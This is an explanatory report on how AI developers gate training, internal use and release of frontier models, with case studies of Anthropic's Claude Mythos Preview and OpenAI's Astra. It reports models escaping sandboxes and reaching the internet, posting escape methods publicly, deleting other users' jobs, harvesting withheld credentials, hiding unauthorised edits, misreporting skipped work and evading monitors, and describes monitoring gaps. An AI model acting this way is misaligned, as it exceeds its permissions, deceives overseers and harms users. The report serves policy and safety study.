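As a hypothetical example of how these parts support one another, suppose that a model tries to break out in one run out of ten, containment stops nine in ten attempts, and monitoring catches nine in ten of the rest. If the layers fail independently, an undetected breakout would happen in one run out of 1,000. But a model clever enough to escape a sandbox may also be good at hiding from monitors. If monitoring caught only half of the successful escapes, the figure would be one run in 200. A reviewer should therefore ask for evidence of how the layers perform against the same capable model, rather than accept a separate test of each.

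In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) doubts that safety engineering methods work for advanced AI at all. An engineer first draws a boundary around the system and takes responsibility for whatever is inside it. If the boundary is too small, the safety argument leaves out risks that the designer should have dealt with.

Eight days before OpenAI published its guidelines, an agent working on a search task in one of its training runs sent questions to an outside chatbot through a badly configured DNS service, which translates internet names into addresses. A safety case that treated DNS as part of the background would have missed this route. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and concedes that it can't yet make its arguments as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of AI ability brings new complexity.

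Under the guidelines, someone from another team also reviews the documents and writes a dissent report, looking for weaknesses in the argument and estimating the risk independently. The training team has to respond to the report. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. OpenAI also wants a plan ready for pausing every affected run at once if someone later discovers a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw.

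These rules are much stricter than OpenAI's release process, in which the Safety Advisory Group has no veto. But in September they were still guidelines that OpenAI was putting into practice internally and expected to revise.

Under the 2025 framework, development halts by default if a model reaches Critical, the level for the most dangerous models, before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards for that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company first needed those safeguards in 2026, when it rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity.

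Anthropic's current policy includes a comparable halt only if the company has a clear lead over its rivals. Outsiders can criticize the argument in Anthropic's published Risk Reports, but a training run can continue while they do.

Google DeepMind specifies which safeguards a model needs at each stage, and these depend on the kind of danger, as the table shows. Security here means protecting the weights against theft and tampering.

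| Level the model has reached | To continue development | For internal use | For external release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the listed levels | Nothing further | Nothing further | Nothing further |
| Misuse, such as help with weapons or hacking | Security | Security | Security and safeguards against misuse |
| AI research or misalignment | Security | Security, plus safeguards against harmful behaviour if the use is high-risk | Security and safeguards against harmful behaviour |

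Google DeepMind sensibly requires security from the start, but it may accept less than the level it recommends, for example if its protection matches what other companies give similar models. The table also lists no required safeguards at the development stage against what a model itself might do during training. Google DeepMind published these rules in April 2026, three months before the attack on Hugging Face showed that a model can cause harm at that stage without anyone stealing it.

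### Opening a model to staff

OpenAI described its internal gate on 18 November 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before moving to the next stage. A report by the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the checks in detail.

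During research, OpenAI keeps the model inside three layers of isolation. The innermost is a sandbox that limits what the model may do. Around that, a virtual machine separates the work from the computer it runs on, and an outer boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break through these layers.

Internal deployment ends this isolation. The model may have access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and computing infrastructure. OpenAI considers this a major change in risk because the model's actions directly affect the systems the company uses to build and run its AI.

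Before that step, staff test the model's alignment and its monitorability, meaning how easily a monitor can notice misbehaviour. A model that writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of real work by Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, with the new model.

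A model is less likely to recognize replayed work as a test, but the recorded responses from the company's systems were to an older model's actions. A more capable model may try something that has no recorded response.

For internal use, OpenAI adds the same filters against hacking and biological weapons that it uses for the public. By default, staff who use Codex also have a tool that checks the model's planned actions and sends risky ones back for a person to review. Monitors look especially for attempts to send confidential data outside the company. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI says it may pause training or decide against a release. The Safety Advisory Group can review decisions at every stage but doesn't have to review them all.

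Google DeepMind is more permissive about misuse by its own staff. Under its framework, a model that could help someone build a weapon needs no safeguards against misuse until external release. That is defensible because a company knows its employees and can watch what they do, but the largest developers have thousands of employees, and a single malicious or blackmailed one could misuse the model. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry cover malicious insiders, partly because internal tools can have fewer restrictions than products.

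Anthropic has a 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis of a riskier internal model, but staff may be using the model during that time, so the deadline doesn't work as a gate. The company can still check a model before staff use it, and it held a 24-hour review before giving staff wide access to Claude Mythos Preview.

### Limited and general release

Developers often give a model to a few outsiders before offering it to everyone. They know who these users are and can withdraw access quickly if something goes wrong. OpenAI runs two such programmes for its more capable systems, Daybreak for people who defend computer networks and Rosalind for researchers in the life sciences. It vets applicants and regards the restriction as a safeguard, because attackers can't get the same help.

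Google DeepMind's framework lets the company give a small number of trusted testers access to a model without a full assessment only if the responsible governance body considers the risk acceptable even assuming the model has reached a dangerous level. For a critical level, that judgement requires a safety case. This assumption is a good substitute for a missing test result, as long as the people making the judgement take it seriously. The framework doesn't specify how many testers are allowed.

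OpenAI requires more safety and alignment tests before general release. It rechecks frontier models with an automated system that attacks their safeguards, and publishes the results in a system card. Outside organizations also test its most capable models. Staff review the alerts that monitors raised during internal deployment, to see whether the model's behaviour has changed.

Internal use can reveal problems that tests are too small to find. If a model does something dangerous in one session out of 100,000, a test of 1,000 sessions has about a 1% chance of including a case. After 300,000 sessions of internal use, the chance is about 95%. By then the dangerous behaviour has probably already happened inside the company, so OpenAI also needs the earlier checks.

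When Google DeepMind judges the risk that a released model will be misused, it considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If a rival already sells a similar model with few safeguards, Google DeepMind may conclude that its own release adds little risk. This could well be true of a single release, but the reasoning has the same weakness as the companies' other allowances for rivals.

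### How quickly work can stop

Reviewers approve a run or a release based on the evidence they have at the time, so the company needs a way to stop work if that evidence changes. OpenAI rebuilt its procedure for stopping work between August and November 2026.

Under the August rules, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects something worrying. If the model has probably crossed an important security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes. The September guidelines add an automatic pause when nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time.

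OpenAI then built a central off switch, which it announced on 9 November. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system connects all of the company's research work that generates model output, and stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also stops the output if Control Room itself fails. Most such systems would let work continue during a fault, but OpenAI accepts lost research time so that it never runs models it can't stop. The system works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers don't have to build a stop function into their own programs.

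The DNS incident of 20 September shows that most of the delay used to come after a person had begun to investigate. The monitoring system detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to look into it three minutes later. Staff stopped the work two and a half hours after that. If the company gave the alert its highest severity rating, this was five times as long as the August rules allowed for ruling out a false alarm. If the company gave it a lower rating, it underrated how serious it was that a model had found a way onto the internet.

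Large groups of agents make such delays more dangerous. OpenAI once used 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem. A group of that size does 25,000 agent-hours of work in two and a half hours, compared with about 97 in 35 seconds. A faster switch therefore helps little while people are still deciding whether to use it. OpenAI has since automated that decision in one clear case, so the system stops the work and calls the security team when monitors detect that a model in research has reached the internet.

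### What the law requires

Governments have begun to attach legal duties to some of these gates, but none of the main laws requires a developer to get permission before starting a training run or releasing a model.

The European Union's AI Act imposes the widest duties, and companies can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. A signatory defines tiers of risk and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. It also chooses points throughout the model's life, such as an amount of training compute or a stage of development, at which it will run extra, lighter tests. Before it puts the model on the European market, it must complete a full risk assessment and normally send a report to the AI Office, the European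 Commission's body for such models.

The forecasts are the part most relevant to planning, because a company that has to write down when it expects a dangerous ability to appear has a reason to check whether its safeguards will be ready by then. The AI Office can also compare the forecast with what happened. Vague estimates would be little use for either, so the value of the forecasts depends largely on how precise an answer the AI Office insists on.

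California's SB 53 emphasizes forecasts less but addresses internal use more explicitly. Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they review risks and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively themselves. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. That threshold is far below the level of harm OpenAI designed its Preparedness Framework to address.

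The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the act closer to California's law.

| Rules | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Forecasts of risk tiers, trigger points for tests, a report before release | Duties apply since August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 |
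| California's SB 53 | A public framework, a report at release, summaries of risk from internal use | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A public framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the European and Californian rules. The document applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework, which remains the basis for OpenAI's decisions and goes beyond what the law requires. It covers released models, and covers internal models only in some cases, for the risk that a model might get around the company's oversight. The legal duties are therefore still strongest at release, much as the companies' own gates used to be.

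Britain's approach is voluntary. AISI wants to develop good technical practice with companies, without imposing requirements. That practice could later become the basis for formal standards.

### Whether the deciders can afford to refuse

At every gate described here, the decision-makers work for the company, which loses money and competitive position if they withhold approval. The harm from a wrong approval would fall mostly on people outside the company. Critics therefore doubt that better documents will change the decisions much.

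According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), two employees emailed top executives about weak security months before the company's models escaped from their test environments. The executives replied that testing had to proceed as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. In this case, the release date influenced both the release decision and how safely staff could run the tests meant to inform it.

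David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and criticized it in an essay in October. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports his view that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, and that the problem is the culture rather than a missing rule. If he is right, new rules will achieve only as much as the people who apply them want. OpenAI responds that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

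The individual vetoes in the September guidelines are OpenAI's most direct answer. If each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of noticing and acting on a serious flaw in a safety case, and they judge independently, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one will block the run. A majority vote would block it only half the time. But if the reviewers read the same documents and feel the same pressure from competitors, they may all miss the flaw, leaving the chance of a veto close to 50%. The dissent report could make their judgements more independent because it gives them information that the training team didn't choose.

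OpenAI also makes the senior leader of a training run personally responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and considers this in performance reviews. A leader who makes a bad decision therefore bears some of the consequences. The incentive works only if a leader who delays a valuable model for good reasons is reviewed as favorably as one who delivers it on schedule.

Employees must also be unafraid to write a dissent report. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warn that the way OpenAI handled their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and accused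 the three of breaking rules on sensitive information. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, employees who are unsure what the rules allow may write milder reports.

Developers do sometimes accept a delay. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after the DNS incident. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company considered such a pause damaging to its competitive position. Staff can also push for delay, and 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition in favour of pacing AI development. But the September pause followed a visible failure. It is much harder to stop a run over an uncomfortable argument in a dissent report when nothing has gone wrong yet.

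Shared rules like those Altman and Brockman propose would make it easier for a developer to refuse to proceed. OpenAI promises to campaign for compatible international standards on when and how development should slow down or stop. Until such standards exist, the gates that best withstand commercial pressure are probably those that stop work automatically, as happens when an alert goes unanswered. An executive who wants to meet a launch date then has to take responsibility for restarting the work.

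## Claude Mythos Preview, a leap the policy did not plan for

In February 2026, Anthropic added an alignment check between training and internal use because a model it was training, later named Claude Mythos Preview, seemed likely to be unusually capable. Until then, staff could use a checkpoint in their daily work as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready, even in programming tools that let a model take many actions without asking for approval each time. Anthropic now worried that a misaligned model might damage the company from inside its own systems, so for the first time it held a model back for 24 hours while staff examined its alignment.

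### The 24-hour review

Only a small testing group could use the model during the review. Specialists in alignment, security and the inner workings of models ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. In one, an AI system put the model in situations that might tempt it to misbehave. The team repeated this audit after suppressing the patterns inside the model that represent being tested. Another assessment replayed a week of real prompts from the company's programming agents. The team also checked whether the model could evade safeguards, whether it underperformed on purpose, and how much it could work out without writing down its reasoning. Security staff tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's root cryptographic keys. Research leaders then considered a single recommendation based on all the results.

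The team found no sign that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own, and recommended going ahead. The model refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing a secret task without a monitor noticing, and it could do more reasoning without writing it down. It also sometimes claimed to have completed steps that it had skipped, or submitted mathematical proofs that it knew were wrong. Wide internal use began on 24 February.

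Anthropic later called the review a coarse check for the most acute risks and listed its weaknesses. Staff had not rehearsed the tests on an earlier checkpoint, so they lost time to technical problems. The automated auditor could not convincingly imitate very long working sessions, which worried the company most. Restricting access to a few people made the review safer but meant the model was used for fewer kinds of work. The short deadline encouraged the team to look for blatant failures.

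A longer review might still have missed the rarest behaviour. In later monitoring, Anthropic found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its programming tool.

### What emerged in internal use

The most worrying behaviour appeared only after the review, as staff used and tested the model more widely. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did both, and the researcher received an unexpected email. The model then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites, which nobody had asked it to do.

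Other incidents arose from ordinary tasks. When asked to stop one evaluation job, the model shut down every user's similar jobs, despite warnings to be careful. It published internal code on a public web page against a user's wishes. It searched the memory of running programs for passwords and other credentials that staff had withheld. In one of the rare cover-ups, it edited files it had no permission to change and kept the edits out of the project's history.

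Anthropic believes the model was trying to finish its assigned tasks by reckless means and had no hidden goal. On nearly every measure, it was Anthropic's best-aligned model so far, yet Anthropic thought it probably posed the greatest alignment risk of any model the company had released. A more capable model can do more damage when it goes wrong, and people trust it with harder work and watch it less closely. A plan that relaxes controls as models' average behaviour improves could therefore increase the danger.

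After the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic added reinforcement learning tasks that penalized the model for giving itself extra permissions, destroying things to get around an obstacle, or doing far more than the user had asked, according to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). Some tasks began after the model had apparently misbehaved, to teach it to admit the problem and avoid making it worse. Staff didn't copy the incidents into training, and they kept the new tasks different from the company's tests so that the test results would stay informative. Anthropic saw no misbehaviour as severe as those incidents in the final version, though the model still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake.

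In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argue that tests before deployment can no longer be the main means of control. They want developers to extend a model's access in stages, monitor it live, and decide repeatedly whether it may continue. The incidents support this argument, since internal use revealed what the review had missed.

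But monitoring has gaps. Anthropic's system flagged two occasions when Mythos Preview accidentally deleted many computing jobs, but a second filter kept the reports from reaching a researcher. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system, and the best strategy evaded its monitors almost every time. Most of this monitoring also happens after the model has acted, which is too late if the model has sent the weights to an outside server. A developer therefore still needs the early review.

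### The jump in hacking ability

To break into a computer system, an attacker has to find a flaw in its software and then write an exploit, which uses the flaw to make the system do something it shouldn't. Claude Opus 4.6 had already helped find flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser, but it produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts.

Anthropic turned this work into a test, giving each model five attempts at each of 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox. Mythos Preview reliably identified the most useful flaws and used four different ones to run its own code. Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably. The test was easier than a real attack because Anthropic had removed Firefox's sandbox and some of its other defences. But Anthropic also found that Mythos Preview could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems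 and browsers with little human guidance.

Standard cybersecurity tests could no longer measure the model properly. It solved all 35 Cybench challenges that Anthropic tried, in all ten attempts. On CyberGym it scored 83%, up from about two-thirds for Opus 4.6. In outside testing, an early checkpoint became the first model to break into a simulated corporate network, a task that would take an expert more than ten hours. However, the network had no active defenders, and the checkpoint failed against a simulated industrial system. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reported similar findings and described the model as a step up from earlier ones in a field where models were already improving fast.

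On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not offer Mythos Preview to the general public. Instead, it gave access to organizations that maintain important software, on condition that they use the model only for cybersecurity. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. Because defenders often need the same help as attackers, Anthropic did not block dangerous requests from these partners. It monitored their use and relied mainly on its choice of users to prevent misuse.

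Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. It combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index, and most of those tests measure how well a model develops exploits. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. A planner relying on that trend would have expected a model this strong in about November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend.

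The gain in finding flaws was harder to measure. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if people had spent as much on the search. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked tool for transferring data, learned of only one minor flaw from Mythos Preview and received four false alarms. The model's clearest advantages were generally raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious, which saves defenders time.

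Epoch AI also explains why some people thought the leap was exaggerated. Some early comparisons used a checkpoint that was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, while the version released to partners in April was much stronger. A developer that set its safeguards by the early checkpoint would have underestimated the released model in the same way.

### An ability missing from the thresholds

Anthropic stated in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to restrict Mythos Preview. It assessed the model against the four thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on the day wide internal use began, and concluded that the risk of catastrophe was still low. None of the four thresholds covered hacking, the ability on which Anthropic based its release decision.

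Anthropic's previous policy had at least named cyber operations as an ability to watch, though it set no threshold. The company also had a warning in February, when its hacking tests proved too easy for Opus 4.6. OpenAI had set a threshold for hacking and expected a model to reach it soon, so by 5 February it had a monitor ready that could block dangerous requests from the public. Anthropic had not yet released such safeguards for a model as strong as Mythos Preview, so its safest choice was to withhold it from the public.

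Anthropic still made a cautious decision, and a threshold would not have guaranteed a better one. But a threshold would have given staff a reason to start work earlier on safeguards for general release, and outsiders a way to judge whether the company was keeping its word. Without one, the decision depended on what executives thought in the weeks before the announcement.

Anthropic held the 24-hour review because the model seemed very strong in general, not because it had approached a particular threshold. Developers could write this kind of trigger into their policies, requiring a broad review before they decide who may use a model that is far more capable than the last one. This would give them some protection against abilities that nobody thought to list.

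Even a threshold listed in the policy can be hard to apply to a surprising model. Anthropic admitted that its threshold for novel weapons, read literally, already covered Mythos Preview and many other models, because they made expert teams more productive. It said it had meant a much larger gain, like giving a team constant access to a world-leading expert. The evidence is consistent with Mythos Preview falling short of that, since nobody in a trial, with or without help from an early version of the model, produced a catastrophic attack plan free of critical flaws. Anthropic revised the wording on 26 May. But it was still interpreting its own rule after seeing the results, which is awkward for a promise meant to be fixed in advance.

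### Measuring the departure from the trend

The leap also raised the question of whether AI was now speeding up AI research, which could have put Anthropic over its automated-research threshold. To investigate, the company adapted the Epoch Capabilities Index, using results from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, many of them internal. A statistical method places benchmark difficulty and model ability on the same scale, so staff can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

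Anthropic plotted the scores of its best models over time and fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones. It then calculated

slope ratio = (points gained per month in the later period) / (points gained per month in the earlier period)

The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three recent models marked the start of the later period. This choice matters because there are so few models. Suppose models released four months apart score 100, 104, 108 and 120. If the later period starts at the third model, progress has tripled, from one point a month to three. If it starts at the second, progress has only doubled, because the later period now includes four months at the old rate. Anthropic also had few benchmarks hard enough for Mythos Preview, which made the model's score uncertain.

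Even so, the trend had clearly steepened, and most of the range was above the doubling specified in the threshold. Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI-driven research was not the cause.

Anthropic had interviewed the people behind the main advances, who said they had received little help from the AI models of the time. This is the most direct evidence, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic keeps the advances secret, though it gave some outside reviewers more detail.

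Anthropic also pointed out that the index is backward-looking. Mythos Preview could not have helped to build itself, so any AI contribution must have come from weaker models. That is a fair defence of Mythos Preview, but it would not be reassuring if AI had caused the acceleration, because the feedback loop would then have begun even earlier.

Another reason was that the productivity gains appeared too small to double the pace of progress. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But because research also depends on computing power, Anthropic calculated that doubling the pace would take a gain roughly ten times as large. If the relationship is a simple power law in which a fortyfold gain in productivity doubles progress, a fourfold gain speeds it up by a factor of only about 1.3. Nobody can measure these quantities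 well, but the estimates would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion.

Finally, staff had looked into early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. The contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan a person had given it.

In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz offers an explanation that doesn't depend on AI researchers. He thinks the model fits the trend, given its larger size and the time since its predecessor. But he considers the renewed ability to build larger models a break in the trend, which a planner would have had to foresee.

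Anthropic based its final decision mostly on its experience of working with the model. Its Responsible Scaling Officer judged that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing the company's researchers. The model invented facts when a quick check would have given the answer, and in one case it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeats of the same code, to try to get a better measurement by chance. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. None of the 16 people surveyed about Opus 4.6 had thought that model could replace one. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

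### Oversights found late

While assessing Mythos Preview, Anthropic also found errors in its own training, monitoring, testing and security. It did not think the errors created a significant danger at the model's level of ability, but said that this standard of care would not be good enough for more capable models.

The most important error exposed the model's written reasoning to the software that assigned rewards, although Anthropic had meant to keep it hidden. This happened in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, across three kinds of task: operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. A model rewarded partly for reasoning that looks good may learn to leave out anything that looks bad, and monitors then lose one of their best clues.

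Anthropic doesn't know how much harm this error did. In one test, a model has to complete a harmful secret task alongside an ordinary one without alerting a monitor. Earlier models almost never succeeded when they reasoned at length, but Mythos Preview succeeded about 4% of the time. This may be because it was more capable, or because the error taught it to keep its intentions out of its reasoning. The error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, both already released, so some of the evidence about their safety was weaker than Anthropic had believed.

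Other mistakes could have made models look less capable than they were. The software for the research tests had limited models to 200,000 tokens at once, even those that could handle a million. On Cybench, the grading had marked some correct answers as wrong. Anthropic reran the research tests for Opus 4.6 and found that the corrected scores did not change its earlier decisions, but it wasn't confident that it had found every such problem.

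### The Risk Report of 24 February

Anthropic published its first Risk Report the same day it opened Mythos Preview to wide internal use. The report did not discuss the new model, and some readers later asked whether it should have.

Anthropic's policy requires a Risk Report to cover an internal model if the company determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. The report must always cover internal models used for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

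The case for including Mythos Preview is that Anthropic was already worried enough to hold an unprecedented review, and later judged the model's misalignment risk to be higher than any previous model's. The case against is that the review had just found no sign of hidden goals, the serious incidents had not yet happened, and Anthropic has always described the overall risk as very low. The wording also leaves the decision to Anthropic, so the company could comply without mentioning the model until it decided that the extra risk was significant.

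The system card explains how Mythos Preview changed the February analysis, but not why the February report left the model out. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic decided against including it or never considered doing so. They learned of the incidents 42 days after wide internal use began.

In May, Anthropic changed its rules for updates between Risk Reports. The current rules set a 30-day deadline that starts when the company decides a model is significantly riskier. If that deadline had applied, and Anthropic had made that decision about Mythos Preview on 24 February, it would have had to publish by 26 March, 12 days before it did. But the company still chooses when to make the decision.

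### How Anthropic handled later models

Anthropic decided to repeat the review before internal use of future models, despite what the first review had missed. It planned to rehearse the tests on earlier checkpoints and run more of them inside the tools staff use. These changes should leave more of the 24 hours for examining the model.

Anthropic also planned safeguards for publicly released models with strong hacking skills. The safeguards would block requests with almost no innocent use, such as creating a computer worm, and would usually block exploit development as well. Anthropic did not announce a similar block on searching for flaws, which defenders do all the time. The stricter treatment of exploit development fits Epoch AI's later finding that the model's clearest advance was in writing exploits.

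On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released its next model of this class in two configurations because it was so powerful. According to its launch announcement, Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so Anthropic had a good idea of the danger while preparing the public version.

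The policy itself changed less. When Anthropic issued version 3.4 in July, it still had no threshold for hacking.

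## OpenAI's training pauses in the summer of 2026

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had a capability threshold for hacking when its models became dangerously good at it. In August 2026, staff found that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level, the higher of the two in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A few weeks earlier, other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal hacking test. Astra was not involved in the break-in, but the two events together led OpenAI to stop or delay several kinds of work.

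### From the break-in to the release

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led the company to investigate. The next day, staff connected the activity to Hugging Face, and on 21 July OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility. It immediately paused research work in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access. It also stopped reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, including some of Astra's training.

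In early August, tests over a few days showed a large advance in Astra's programming and hacking abilities. OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capability, and announced this the next day. It had given the public a month's notice in the case of biology.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause and said its largest planned RL run was still on hold. It told reporters the same day that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The large run restarted on 28 August, two days after OpenAI published its report on the break-in. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September and released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, four weeks after the first warning.

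### Three separate pauses

OpenAI stopped three kinds of work for different lengths of time. The headline of Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) includes only the best-known of these measures.

| Work | When it stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research in which advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the break-in, with stricter rules for Astra from 7 August | Gradually, as each project met the new security rules |
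| RL training of the latest models meant for release | After the break-in | After two weeks |
| The largest RL run, for future versions of Astra | On hold by 18 August | 28 August |

The research pause was the most complicated. OpenAI fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way for models to run code, then reviewed each project separately. It moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first. A significant number of Astra projects were still waiting on 18 August.

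The pause in RL training affected models that were close to becoming products, while the hold on the largest run delayed the next generation. It is unclear how far the largest run had got, because OpenAI called it "planned" in August but said in September that it had been "restarted". Smaller training runs and tests continued throughout, partly to collect evidence about the models' behaviour, though OpenAI was still holding back some small experimental runs on 1 September.

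### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI thought the score might be too high because Astra's training data probably described some of the flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled another and used that. Staff therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used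 two previously unknown flaws.

The most direct evidence came from long attacks on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the software's source code and up to 64 helper agents, then supervised without offering ideas. Astra broke out of a widely used browser after 29 hours, though that copy lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. In a separate trial, it started from an ordinary user account on a well-protected operating system and gained full control in less than 12 hours.

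Tests by Irregular, an outside security company, gave more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest real-world challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but never succeeded against a fully hardened target and solved none of the seven most difficult. The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's published examples of fully independent success cover one browser and one operating system, so a strict reader could question the rating. Outsiders can't check the examples because OpenAI is withholding the products' names until their makers fix the flaws.

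Even so, a model that can do this to two heavily defended products in a few days could probably do it to others. The review *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* harshly criticizes much of OpenAI's evidence but accepts the Critical rating. Rating the model too high would also have been safer than rating it too low, since it would mainly have delayed OpenAI.

### The conditions for restarting and for release

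Before restarting the large run, OpenAI set new rules for its research systems. Code written by a model had to run in stronger isolation, and a single breach could no longer be enough to gain access to the internet or other internal networks. OpenAI also required monitoring of all RL training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. For Astra, the requirement covered all tool use. OpenAI also wanted stronger evidence of alignment and used the smaller runs to collect it.

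OpenAI said it restarted the run once the new requirements were in place. Its posts describe what it improved but give no test score or amount of evidence that the run had to reach, so outsiders can't judge whether the improvements were enough. Two days before the restart, OpenAI was still working on clearer rules about who could stop a run and who could approve restarting it. OpenAI published its detailed guidelines for approving training runs a month later.

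OpenAI also had to protect Astra's early versions from theft and misuse. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), the company encrypted the checkpoints and required a version to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. Staff then had only restricted access for an initial period.

OpenAI prepared for two dangers in the public release, one of which was that criminals would use Astra for cyberattacks. In tests with prompts designed to defeat its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In its own search, OpenAI found new ways to get Astra's help with exploits and then countered them. Four outside companies found no weakness that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give vetted defenders access later.

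The other danger was that Astra would attack something on its own initiative, as the models in the Hugging Face incident had. OpenAI gave models some of the hardest tasks from the same hacking test, along with a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol took that chance in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 of its employees' programming tasks, in which Astra set off about half as many alerts for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

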